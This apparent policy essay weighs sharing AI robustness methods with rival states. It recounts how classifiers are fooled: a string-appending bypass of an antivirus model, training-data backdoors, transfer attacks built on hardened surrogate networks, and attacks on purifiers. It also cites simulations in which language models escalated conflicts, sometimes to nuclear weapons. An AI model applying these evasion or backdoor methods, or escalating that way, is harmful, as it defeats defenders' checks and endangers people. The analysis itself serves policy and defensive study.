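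A general kind of weakness may last for many years even though each particular trick soon stops working. Hoffman describes how the security firm Skylight Cyber studied an antivirus program made by Cylance, which used machine learning. Skylight found that the program strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. When Skylight added those strings to 384 malicious files, the program passed 84% of them as safe. Cylance disputed that the trick worked universally and claimed to have fixed it soon after learning of it, but other strings might still have worked.

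The attacker Hoffman describes needs to know how a model works to fool it reliably. A surrogate model helps only if it resembles the target, and sending test inputs to the real model may alert its owner. The safest option may be to break into the defender's network long before any conflict and steal the model or its training data, or to plant a backdoor while the model is still in development. In one demonstration, researchers altered 1% of the training data, and 97% of malicious files carrying the backdoor's trigger got past the finished model.

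The defender has a similar problem because it cannot train a model against every possible trick. It may break into its enemy's network to find out which ones the enemy has prepared. Each side may then mistake the other's spying for preparation for an attack. Hoffman adds that an attack designed for one version of a model may stop working when the model changes, which gives a state a reason to use the attack early in a crisis. He presents all this as a possible worst case, not a prediction.

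The argument applies only partly to launchers. An antivirus program scans new files all day, so an attacker can keep trying. Hoffman cites Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike, who pointed out that a detector that catches 99% of attacks will almost certainly miss at least one in 500 tries (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is more than 99%). Hoffman contrasts this with autonomous weapons, which meet their enemies only occasionally. The dummies' owner may get a single try, and the rival gets no practice against them. The owner therefore has more reason to doubt that the dummies work, but also more reason to expect that the rival won't discover the weakness in peacetime.

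The pressure to act early is also weaker for dummies than for a cyberattack. Putting plywood launchers on a road does no damage in the rival's country, and the main drawback of showing them too early is that the rival has more time to study them.

### The race between war and discovery

A simple model can show how much the shelf life matters. It is only an illustration and comes from no published study. Suppose that war breaks out at a constant rate *h* per year and that the rival closes the weakness at a constant rate *q* per year, whether by learning a method, buying a sensor or catching a spy's report. In any short period, the chance of war is proportional to *h* and the chance of closure to *q*. The weakness is still open when war comes only if war comes first, and the chance of that is

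*h* / (*h* + *q*).

Let *h* be 0.02, which means one war every 50 years on average. Suppose sharing raises *q* to 1, so that the rival takes a year on average to close any weakness.

| Closure rate *q* without sharing | Average shelf life | Still open at war, without sharing | Still open at war, with sharing | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 9% | 2% | 7 |
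| 0.05 | 20 years | 29% | 2% | 27 |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 50% | 2% | 48 |

A deception that would last only two years without sharing will almost certainly expire before a war, so its owner loses very little by sharing. One that would last 20 years has a fair chance of being useful, and sharing removes nearly all of that chance.

These figures can replace two of the probabilities in the earlier estimate of the expected loss, because *q* already includes both the rival's own progress and the wait for a war. The estimate still uses 0.7 for the chance that the dummies work and 0.7 for the chance that the shared methods would expose them. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 27%, or about 13% of the option's value, if the dummies would have lasted 20 years, and less than 1% if they would have lasted two.

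The result depends on how close war seems. If *h* is 0.2, or one war every five years, sharing a two-year weakness lowers the chance that it is still open when war starts from 29% to 17%. A state that expects to fight soon therefore has a much stronger reason to keep even short-lived weaknesses secret. By this reasoning, Ukraine, which is already at war with Russia, could share hardly anything with it.

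In the model, a weakness is either open or closed on the day war begins, so the model leaves out what the rival discovers during the war and treats a weakness that lasts a day like one that lasts a year. Window, the British radar chaff, worked on the first night but was much less effective within a month. Sharing could also help a rival learn faster during the war. If German engineers had known nothing about Doppler in July 1943, they would have needed longer to build Würzlaus, their countermeasure to Window. An army that expects months of fighting should therefore worry about methods that help a rival adapt, even if they expose none of its deceptions in advance. This matters less for nuclear launchers, since the war might be over within hours.

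The model also leaves out replacement deceptions. When the Germans came to depend on their running commentary, the RAF jammed the radio channels that carried it, and on one raid against Stuttgart, with the help of a diversion, its losses fell to 1.2%. A state that can keep inventing deceptions loses less when one expires, but the launcher owner can't easily replace its dummies.

The real rates also change. As a crisis approaches, the rival will probably inspect suspicious trucks more closely, so *q* may rise just when the owner needs it to stay low. Sharing might also make war less likely, which would lower *h*.

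Finally, the owner may not know whether the weakness still works. In January 1944 the Germans shot down a British aircraft carrying Oboe, a radio system for guiding bombers, and within a week they were jamming its signals. The British moved Oboe to new wavelengths but kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, and the Germans went on jamming it for more than six months. A rival that has seen through the dummies could likewise say nothing and let the owner keep building them.

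### Which deceptions last

Sharing robustness methods gives up the most power to deceive where a weakness would otherwise last longest. The weakness that dazzle paint on Russian trucks exploits is short-lived, because Ukrainian drones photograph new examples every day. A pattern that an attacker computes against a surrogate network may not last much longer. The rival will replace its own network every year or two for reasons unrelated to deception, and the pattern may not work on the new one.

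A backdoor could last far longer. Hoffman notes that developers often build a new model by adapting an existing one, and that a backdoor can pass from the old model to the new. Robustness methods aren't aimed at backdoors, so sharing these methods with a rival would barely change how long a backdoor lasts.

Jamming that exploits a sensor's physics lasts as long as the sensor does, which for a satellite may be ten years or more. Better sensors end it. In the Second World War, the Germans set out radar reflectors in open country to imitate towns and mislead British bombers. The British overcame this decoy by introducing a better radar, rather than by improving how they interpreted the old radar's picture. The new version of the bombers' H2S radar, which entered service in November 1943, had such a sharp picture that a convincing site would have needed 500 reflectors per square mile, each set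 to within a third of a degree.

Dummies that stay in a warehouse until a crisis may stay usable for decades. Adversarial training would hardly help a rival expose them, so sharing it would leave *q* close to 0.05. If sharing raised *q* to 0.06, the chance that the dummies still work when war comes would fall from 29% to 25%, a loss of about 4 percentage points instead of 27.

Advice on combining sensors is more dangerous to share, since cold dummies could fool a rival for 20 years simply because nobody there thought to check for heat. The dummies' owner could still protect itself by fitting them with heaters before its engineers start teaching the rival, much as Britain modified its own radars before it first dropped foil to jam enemy radar.

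## Whether any robustness knowledge is defensive only

Fitting heaters to sixty dummies before teaching the rival about heat sensors would be expensive. The owner could avoid this expense by teaching only purely defensive knowledge, if any exists. But "purely defensive" has at least three meanings, and a method can be defensive in one sense but not another.

### Three meanings of "defensive only"

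Someone who calls a piece of knowledge defensive might mean that:

- nobody can use it to attack;
- it takes no counter-AI option from the state that shares it; or
- it helps the recipient only when the recipient is defending itself.

Sharing a purely defensive method can still take an option away from the sharer, because an attack is useless if the rival has a perfect defence against it. Würzlaus, for example, was a German modification that let radars tell bombers from Window, the foil the RAF dropped to confuse radar. Germany could not bomb anyone with Würzlaus, but its whole purpose was to take Window away from the RAF.

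Knowledge can also help attackers without weakening the sharer's ability to deceive the rival's AI. Instructions for printing a patch that hides a car from a street camera would help soldiers and criminals hide cars, but the sharer's dummy launchers would work as well as before.

An engineer who calls a method defensive probably means that it contains no attack. But such a method could still expose the sharer's deceptions, and the argument against sharing depends on whether it would. The table gives a verdict on each kind of knowledge for a sharer that relies on dummy launchers.

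| Kind of knowledge | Can anyone attack with it? | Does it expose the dummies? | Does it help the rival's own attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Test suites | Yes | Only if they include decoys | Yes |
| Trained robust models | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Certified bounds | No | Hardly | A little |
| Cross-checking sensors | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Systems that stop when confidence is low | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

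The last column never contains a plain "no", because an army that uses image recognition to spot incoming drones also uses it to choose targets, and the same methods harden the networks for both tasks.

### Methods that contain an attack

Adversarial training runs an attack on every training picture, so anyone who can carry it out can also craft adversarial inputs. The overlap is closest in free adversarial training, a version that needs less computation, which Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used in *Defense That Attacks* to harden networks of 36 designs. The computer passes the error backwards through the network once to find both how to change the weights to reduce the error and how to change the picture to increase it. The software uses the first result to harden the network and the second to prepare its next attack. In practice, sharing this method reveals little, since anyone can download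 ready-made attacks, including those in GARD's toolbox.

Test suites contain attacks too. People can also learn from a good suite how to predict whether an attack will work on a system they can't access, which may be more useful to a deceiver than the attacks themselves. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared seven published attacks on one network and tried them on three others. When the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, or about 6%, the best one fooled the other networks 72% of the time. With a limit of 4/255 it fooled them only 14% of the time, although it still fooled the original network 96% of the time. The larger limit may have let the attacks succeed partly by degrading the images, so testing at that limit may overstate how well they work on other networks. A rival that learned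 to test more strictly would stop relying on patterns that fool only the network they were prepared on, so lessons in testing could improve its deceptions as well as its defences.

Results from tests of the sharer's own weapons would be far more dangerous to share, because the rival would learn from them which deceptions to use against those weapons.

### Hardened networks as surrogates

The sharer could hand over a hardened network instead of teaching the method used to harden it. The rival could use the network immediately, and the sharer would not have to explain how it was built. But the rival could also use it as a surrogate for developing attacks on other people's networks, and hardened networks make unusually good surrogates.

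Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, demonstrated this with networks of one design, ResNet-50, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. They took 1,000 photographs, each of a different kind of object, and chose a wrong label at random for each. For each ResNet-50, they altered every photograph, by no more than 16/255 per pixel, until the network gave it the chosen label. They then showed the altered photographs to networks of other designs. The table gives the share that received the chosen label.

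| Network under attack | Ordinary surrogate | Slightly hardened surrogate (ε = 0.1) | More strongly hardened surrogate (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

In this table, ε limits the total distance an attack could move a training picture, rather than the change in each pixel. ViT and CLIP are transformers, unlike the ResNet-50, and attacks from an ordinary surrogate almost never worked on them.

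Springer and his co-authors explain the result by the features each network relies on. An ordinary network uses many faint patterns that other networks may not, so a perturbation that exploits them often fails elsewhere. A slightly hardened network relies on features that overlap with those of every network they tested. With too much hardening, the surrogate no longer uses faint patterns that ordinary networks still rely on, and the attack weakens again.

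The experiment is relevant to dummies because it forced a particular wrong answer. An attacker who wants a rival's software to report a launcher in an empty field needs it to output the label "launcher", and any other mistake is useless. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes slightly robust surrogates as an accepted way to craft attacks that force a chosen label.

Later studies disagree about whether hardened surrogates produce stronger attacks on ordinary networks. Awad and colleagues tried eight surrogates on sixteen larger networks. Hardened networks classified 48% of pictures correctly when the attack came from an ordinary surrogate and 13% when it came from a hardened one. For ordinary networks, the figures were 33% and 27%. But in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) tested nine attacks on 181 networks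 and found that ordinary surrogates worked much better against ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, attacks from ordinary surrogates raised the error of ordinary networks by 71 percentage points on average, compared with 21 points for a typical hardened surrogate.

The difference probably comes from the set-ups. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, the limit that Wang and Zheng's team criticises, and counted every wrong answer, including those on pictures the network would have misclassified anyway. Fenaux and colleagues used limits of 4/255 and 8/255. Their surrogates came from RobustBench and were probably much more hardened than the slightly robust networks that Springer's team found best.

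Across the studies, hardened surrogates are better for fooling hardened targets. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the best attack raised the error of hardened networks by 4.6 points when built on an ordinary surrogate and by 17.2 points when built on a hardened one. Even the larger effect is modest, and Wang and Zheng's team found a smaller one. In their test, attacks limited to perturbations of 4/255 transferred between four hardened classifiers only about 6% of the time.

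Sharing a hardened network therefore gives the rival a slightly better tool for attacking the sharer's other hardened networks. The rival would gain less from a network like those on RobustBench, which the rival can already download.

### What a shared method reveals about the sharer

Sharing a method may also reveal how the sharer protects its own systems, since the rival can reasonably guess that the sharer uses what it teaches. How much this weakens the sharer depends on the method. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also studied purification, in which software cleans a picture before the classifier receives it, for example by blurring it, compressing it or having a generative model redraw it. They prepared an attack on one public purifier and tried it unchanged on eight others. It succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, even though the purifiers worked in quite different ways.

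An attacker who knew only that a system used some kind of purifier could therefore do very well. But the team used the same classifier behind every purifier, so the attacker effectively knew half of the system. The team argues that the shared classifier can't explain the result, because attacks prepared on weak purifiers did badly against strong ones. Still, a rival facing a classifier it has never seen would presumably succeed less often.

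Fenaux and colleagues measured what a defender loses by revealing only that it hardens its network. They treated the contest as a game in which the attacker chooses a surrogate and the defender chooses whether to harden. For one attack on ImageNet, the target made these shares of errors:

| | Target not hardened | Target hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

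An attacker who knows that the target network is hardened picks a hardened surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.4%. If the defender keeps its choice secret and leaves the network unhardened 21.5% of the time, the attacker can't match it reliably and causes an error rate of 36.1% whichever surrogate it picks. Secrecy lowers the error rate by a third of a percentage point here. Revealing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by much more than one point.

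A sharer should therefore worry little about revealing that it hardens its networks, and more about teaching the rival the method that protects its own most exposed systems. It could teach a different method, or protect its own systems in several ways, as Wang and Zheng's team recommend. These attacks also require control over every pixel, which an enemy seldom has in satellite images.

### Methods that contain no attack

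Calculating the certified bound of randomized smoothing involves no attack. The bound could help a rival only if the sharer published it for one of its own networks, because the rival would then know that smaller changes to that network's inputs are not worth trying. Teaching the method takes away almost none of the sharer's ability to fool the rival's AI with decoys, since the guarantee does not cover them.

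Cross-checking sensors can expose dummies that have fooled the rival's camera for years, though it looks just as innocent. A lesson on comparing a camera with a heat sensor gives nobody a way to fool either of them. It does remind decoy builders which signals to copy, but they hardly need the reminder, since Singer and Graham report that the Chinese company Huaqin Technology sells camouflage that hides an object's radar, infrared and visual signatures together. Of the methods in the table, cross-checking is the most like the perfect shield.

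Some systems stop if no label scores above a confidence threshold set by engineers. The software reports no match, and a person takes over or the weapon holds fire. Related software rejects pictures that show signs of tampering. Wang, Zheng and colleagues left such detectors out of their experiments because they don't expect detectors to share weaknesses the way hardened networks do.

An enemy may be able to make these systems stop by lowering the software's confidence, which is usually easier than making it report something false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software examines 1,000 vehicles an hour and refers the doubtful 2%, or 20 vehicles, to analysts who can check 40. If the enemy sends out 100 oddly painted trucks an hour and half of them fall below the confidence threshold, analysts receive 70 referrals an hour and leave 30 unchecked. After four hours the backlog is 120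 vehicles. The noise attacks in Chinese doctrine have a similar aim, which Singer and Graham describe as clogging an opponent's decisions.

Teaching a rival to build systems that stop when an input is doubtful may give the sharer a new way to disrupt them, even if it weakens an old deception. Whether dummy launchers still work depends on what the rival does with doubtful objects. If it refuses to fire at them, a dummy that causes doubt draws no missile, but a real launcher that causes the same doubt survives. If the rival has missiles to spare, it can fire at every doubtful object.

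The sharer may benefit most from what the rival learns about its own software. If that software estimated its accuracy correctly, unlike the overconfident US Air Force program, the rival would be less likely to believe that it could find every launcher, which is the doubt the launchers' owner wants it to have.

### Giving the fix without the reason

A sharer might also hand over a finished defence without revealing the attack it defeats. American agencies have twice released a cryptographic standard this way, and both times outsiders eventually worked out the attack.

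In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. IBM designed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the US government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Coppersmith (1994), who worked on the cipher, gives the designers' account in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its S-boxes, eight tables that each turn six bits into four.

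The reasons concerned an attack now known as differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes part of the key, *k*, into each message by flipping certain bits, an operation written ⊕. Since it flips the same bits in both, the key drops out of the difference:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

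The attacker can therefore follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key. An S-box can change the difference in several ways, some more likely than others. If the encrypted messages have the difference that a likely path would produce, the attacker can work out some bits of the key.

IBM chose the tables so that no path was likely. For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs may lead to the same output difference, a chance of one in four. The designers also made every difference pass through many S-boxes, on average at least 1.6 in each round of the cipher. Over 12 rounds that is about 19 boxes, and if they are treated as independent, the chance of any one path is at most one in 4¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion. The best attack on DES that Coppersmith describes needs some 160 trillion chosen messages, which makes it impractical.

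After talks with the NSA, IBM kept these rules secret. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers, and so weakened an American advantage. Many people suspected that the tables hid a trap door. Outsiders recovered several of the rules by studying the tables, and in 1988 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the attack independently. Just before their book went to press, Coppersmith revealed that IBM had known about the attack since 1974. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that his team had to keep it secret for 18 years.

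The published fix protected everyone who used DES, including people the NSA may have wanted to spy on. But by withholding the reason for the fix, the United States kept the attack for use on ciphers whose designers did not know about it. The attack could have worked on other ciphers, since researchers used closely related methods around 1990 to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT.

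The second case involves a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short digest that people can sign. An attacker looks for a collision, two messages with the same digest, because a signature on one is then valid for the other. The US standards agency NIST adopted the Secure Hash Algorithm in 1993. In April 1994 NIST announced that it would correct a "minor flaw" that NSA mathematicians had found in their own formula, but did not say what it was. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1995) made the corrected version, SHA-1, official, and cryptographers now call the original SHA-0.

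SHA-0 and SHA-1 differ in a single operation. Both stretch 16 blocks of a message into 80 by combining earlier blocks, but SHA-1 also shifts each new block by one bit. Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, who worked at a French military electronics centre, found why this matters. In SHA-0, each of the 32 bit positions in a block develops independently, so a computer can check all 65,536 starting patterns for one position and pick those whose changes cancel out. The shift in SHA-1 mixes the positions, so they can't be checked separately in this way.

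SHA-0 has a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2⁸⁰ messages. *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (Chabaud and Joux) describes an attack that takes about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly half a million times fewer. The same method was no faster than trial and error on SHA-1. *Collisions of SHA-0 and reduced SHA-1* (Biham, Chen and colleagues) later reported an actual SHA-0 collision, found in about 2⁵¹ steps.

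SHA-0's weakness became public within about three years of the correction, whereas the reason for the design of DES's S-boxes stayed hidden for well over a decade. One difference between the cases, among many, is that IBM built its defence into DES from the start, so outsiders had no earlier version to compare it with. With SHA, anyone could see exactly what the NSA had changed. Similarly, a rival given an ordinary network and later a hardened one could run both on the same pictures, and the pictures on which they disagreed would suggest which deceptions the sharer had in mind. The sharer would do better to hand over only the hardened network.

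Suspicion would be a bigger obstacle than it was for DES. Outsiders could study the eight small tables in DES, but ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor in a neural network, so a cautious rival might refuse to use a foreign network in its early-warning system. If it did accept the network, its engineers could adapt it to find launchers without learning how the sharer had hardened it.

### Hospitals and protected emblems

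The best candidate for harmless sharing is the ability to recognise hospitals, ambulances and anything else that carries a red cross, red crescent or red crystal. Soldiers must spare these, and no army has a lawful use for a system's failure to recognise them. A system that misses an emblem because of smoke, or because somebody has thrown a patterned sheet over it, may cause a massacre.

An army also may not pretend to be a hospital in order to kill. Article 37 of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that the law protects someone and then betraying that belief. Jackson's examples in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* include luring soldiers into the open with a white flag and pretending to be wounded. He counts killing under cover of medical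 or civilian status among the worst violations. Article 37 expressly permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys. The dummy launchers are a ruse because the law does not protect launchers from attack.

*Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army teaching text, explains that the ban on perfidy covers only perfidy that leads to death, injury or capture, and that the Red Cross could not win support for an absolute ban. A state that painted a red cross on a launcher only to keep it from being bombed might not violate this ban, but it would still break other rules against misusing the emblem. So a state that teaches a rival to recognise protected objects gives up no lawful option.

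Such knowledge is not defensive in the other two senses. A rival needs to recognise hospitals mainly when attacking, and it might strike closer to them once it trusts its software to avoid them. A rival that wanted to bomb hospitals could also use the software to find them, although it could already find most of them on a map.

The argument works for marked objects but not for everything the law protects. The law also protects civilian trucks, and a network that reliably recognises them could nearly find launchers as well, because the search is hard mainly because launchers are difficult to tell apart from trucks. The sharer should therefore limit its help to recognising emblems, hospitals and similar sites, and exclude vehicles without an emblem.

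### A mark that software can verify

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to extend the emblem to computers, because hospitals now depend on them and hackers attack them. The digital emblem would be a cryptographic signature certifying that a server belongs to a hospital or relief organisation. *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (Rodenhäuser, Vignati et al., 2022) reports on consultations with 44 experts from 16 countries. The experts wanted an emblem that is cheap to install, easy to remove and possible for anyone to authenticate. Military hackers added that they must be able to look for it without revealing themselves, or they would avoid looking.

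The consultations raised two main objections, that the emblem might lead attackers to hospitals and that armies might put it on military computers. Rodenhäuser and colleagues reply to the first that skilled hackers can already identify a hospital's network, so the extra danger comes mostly from less skilled ones. A majority of the experts thought that the benefits would probably outweigh the risks. In Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC says that when the Red Cross emblem was new in 1864, people might have feared that marked ambulances would draw more fire, but "the opposite proved true". That is encouraging, but the ICRC is promoting the emblem, and ransomware gangs are not bound by the Geneva Conventions as armies are.

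The signature gives some protection against misuse because a forger can't simply copy it, as he could a painted cross. But a government could still sign for a military server that it falsely calls a hospital, and only law and inspection could deal with that.

The emblem is not in use yet. In July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and Swissinfo reports that testing and refining it will take several years. The United Nations telecommunications agency, the ITU, is due to publish a technical report, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, in January 2028. States will also have to write the emblem into law, as they did in the 1970s with a flashing blue light for medical aircraft. Rival governments seem willing to support the idea. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, an international Red Cross conference adopted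 by consensus a resolution encouraging the work.

Signatures suit the owner of the dummies because checking them involves no image recognition. Software verifies a hospital's signature by arithmetic, so a rival that perfects this software learns nothing about telling a plywood dummy from real equipment. A hospital roof or an ambulance might one day send a signed radio signal, so that a drone could check whether the site or vehicle is protected even if smoke hid the cross. The signal would also reveal the ambulance's location to enemies, which would matter more for an ambulance near the front than for a hospital that everyone can already see.

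### Whether the techniques carry over

Until such signals exist, drones and satellites will have to recognise painted emblems. The methods that keep a network from missing a half-hidden red cross also help it find a half-hidden truck. But these methods are mostly public, so a rival that wanted to use them to find trucks would not need to be taught how to recognise hospitals.

The sharer can reduce the remaining risk by choosing what to hand over. Thousands of labelled pictures of damaged hospitals, faded emblems and ambulances in the snow would help a rival avoid attacking hospitals and ambulances, but would be nearly useless for finding launchers. A trained network carries more risk because the rival's engineers could retrain it to find other objects, though for finding trucks they could start just as well from a network that anyone can download.

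Detecting false hospitals is the riskiest part to teach. Software might check whether a building marked with a red cross is really a hospital by looking for ambulances, heat or people at the door. Analysts look for similar signs when they suspect a launcher is a dummy, so a rival that learned to expose fake hospitals would probably get better at exposing fake launchers. The sharer could instead teach the rival only how to avoid missing real emblems, and advise it to spare everything that carries one. A dishonest army could then protect an ammunition depot by painting a red cross on it, and the rival would have to rely on inspectors, or eventually on signatures, to catch the deception.

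## What sharing would gain, and how it could be arranged

The owner of the dummy launchers wants the rival's software to mistake plywood for missiles. But software that makes this mistake may also mistake an airliner for a bomber, or sunlight for a missile attack. Premise 5 of the argument against sharing is that such errors would harm the sharer less than losing its deceptions would. Whether this is true depends on how often the errors happen and whether robustness methods would prevent them.

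### When a rival's mistake hurts the sharer

Armed forces have shot down airliners several times after mistaking them for military aircraft. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, thought it was a fighter descending towards them. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction.

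Nobody was deceiving either crew. Software that recognised airliners reliably might have made the Iranian crew hesitate, but it probably wouldn't have saved Flight 655, because the American crew disregarded correct information from its computer. A closer example of the target recognition problem is from March 2003, when the software of an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as a missile. The battery shot it down, killing both crew members.

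Ships of countries outside a war are also at risk. In May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said that its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian tanker. A sharer's ships could easily be near a war between its rival and another country, and the sharer would then want the rival's targeting software to work well.

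False alarms of a missile attack could do far more damage. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount the best-known one. In September 1983, Soviet satellites and computers reported five American missiles, one after another. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to notify his superiors of any attack, judged the system was wrong and declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles, a case of distribution shift with no enemy involved.

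The Americans had a similar scare four years earlier, on 9 November 1979, when a training scenario got into the live system at their air defence headquarters in Colorado and the computers showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and called off the alarm. Cross-checking sources in this way is also the method most likely to expose cold dummy launchers.

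A third party could try to cause such an error on purpose. In June 2021 the public system by which ships broadcast their positions showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea, while both ships were in port at Odesa. It remains unclear who faked the tracks, and Russia did not fire at anything because of them. But a targeting network that relied on those broadcasts alone would have reported two NATO warships closing on the base. Lithuania has accused Moscow of something similar, using false signals to steer Ukrainian drones onto allied soil. Sharing robustness methods is most attractive here, since neither side wants an outsider to be able to start a war between them.

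The evidence is thinnest for a crisis in which neither side trusts its sensors. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one study all five models escalated, occasionally as far as nuclear weapons, and a later study of 12 newer models had similar results. As described, though, the experiments examined the models' choices rather than false sensor readings, so they don't show how leaders would behave if they suspected their satellites were giving them false data. Petrov's distrust of his sensors prevented a disaster, but another officer with the same distrust might ignore a real attack, or fire early for fear that the enemy was about to blind him.

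Fujimoto and Benz also cite the policy researcher Chris Meserole's argument that an AI accident would be very hard to de-escalate once the other side had mistaken it for aggression. Governments normally settle such incidents by explaining what went wrong. If a neural network fired a weapon because it failed on unfamiliar data, its owner may be unable to explain the failure convincingly or promise that it won't happen again.

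### How large the gain might be

Nobody knows how likely a false alarm is to start a war, but invented numbers can illustrate what premise 5 requires. Suppose that the rival's warning system raises a serious false alarm once every ten years, and that each has a 1% chance of leading to war. The yearly risk is then 0.1%. If robustness methods halve the number of false alarms, sharing the methods lowers the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points. Over 50 years, the average wait for a war in the earlier model, that adds up to about 2.5 percentage points.

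The loss to set against this is the 13% of the option's value that the owner would give up, in the same model, by teaching a rival to combine sensors when the dummies would otherwise have lasted 20 years. If *C* is the harm that an accidental war would do to the sharer and *V* is the value of the dummies, sharing pays when

0.025 × *C* > 0.13 × *V*,

which means that *C* must be at least five times *V*.

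For most states, an accidental nuclear war would surely be more than five times as bad as losing some decoys. But a state that thinks only its decoys protect it from a disarming first strike might put *V* nearly as high as *C*, and would then refuse to share. A state that also has missiles on submarines has much less reason to refuse.

The choice of method to share matters as much as the ratio. By teaching its rival adversarial training, the owner would lose only about 3% of *V*, but this would do little to prevent false alarms from sunlight on clouds, because the training prepares a network for tiny malicious changes, not unfamiliar weather. Teaching the rival to cross-check sensors would reduce *V* more but prevent more false alarms.

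The gain may shrink if officers come to trust the improved system. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is 0.1% a year. With one false alarm every ten years, about one alarm in a hundred is real, so an officer has good reason to doubt it. If the methods cut false alarms to one a century, about one alarm in eleven is real, and the officer has reason to believe it more readily. If each false alarm then has a 10% chance of leading to war instead of 1%, the yearly risk of war from a false alarm is still 0.1%. A state that shares its methods should therefore want the rival's officers to keep checking alarms for themselves, however good the software becomes.

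### Sound warning, gullible targeting

A state might reasonably want a rival's warning network to be accurate and the rival's launcher-hunting network to stay easy to fool. The two rely on different data. Warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and warning radars track objects in flight, while launcher hunting uses images of vehicles on the ground.

A country can share data that helps its rival avoid mistakes without helping it find targets. Satellite recordings of sunlit clouds, wildfires, gas flares, meteors and civilian space launches would help the rival avoid false alarms of missile attack but would be useless for finding trucks. The radar echoes and flight paths of airliners would help its air defence crews avoid shooting down civilian planes, and pictures of hospitals would help its bomber crews avoid hitting them.

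Methods are harder to confine. Once the rival's engineers know how to combine an infrared satellite with a radar, they can apply the same mathematics to a camera and a heat sensor. The sharer can still limit its help by advising only on how to detect launches. A warning system has to establish only whether anything has been launched, whereas a missile defence has to tell warheads from the decoys that some long-range missiles release in space. Advice on detecting launches therefore gives away little about the sharer's own decoys, provided that its experts refuse to discuss what happens later in the flight.

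The sharer would have no good way to check how the rival uses a method. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors handled a comparable problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions. No instrument can show whether a rival has used a lesson on sensor fusion for warning or for targeting, so the sharer would have to assume it will do both.

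The rival has its own reason for suspicion, because an offer to improve its warning system might look like an attempt to tamper with it. A country planning a surprise attack would like to disable that system first. The rival will probably be less suspicious of data it can inspect and methods it can read about elsewhere than of finished software.

### Two views of what to share

RAND's commentary of January 2025 argues for caution, mainly out of concern that more trustworthy AI would make China a more formidable competitor. It adds that slightly safer but still unreliable AI might end up in weapons and spark a crisis. This objection is harder to answer, because a rival that fixed the sunlight problem might give its software more authority while other problems remained.

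According to the commentary, some safety research also improves AI. A test that measures how well a model can hack could help to train a better hacker, and research into how networks work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. The commentary therefore favors talks on nontechnical subjects. The United States might also learn from these, since all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting. The commentary also argues for starting early, because contact between experts had helped Washington share its nuclear weapon locks with Moscow, while a lack of contact had hindered sharing with China and Pakistan.

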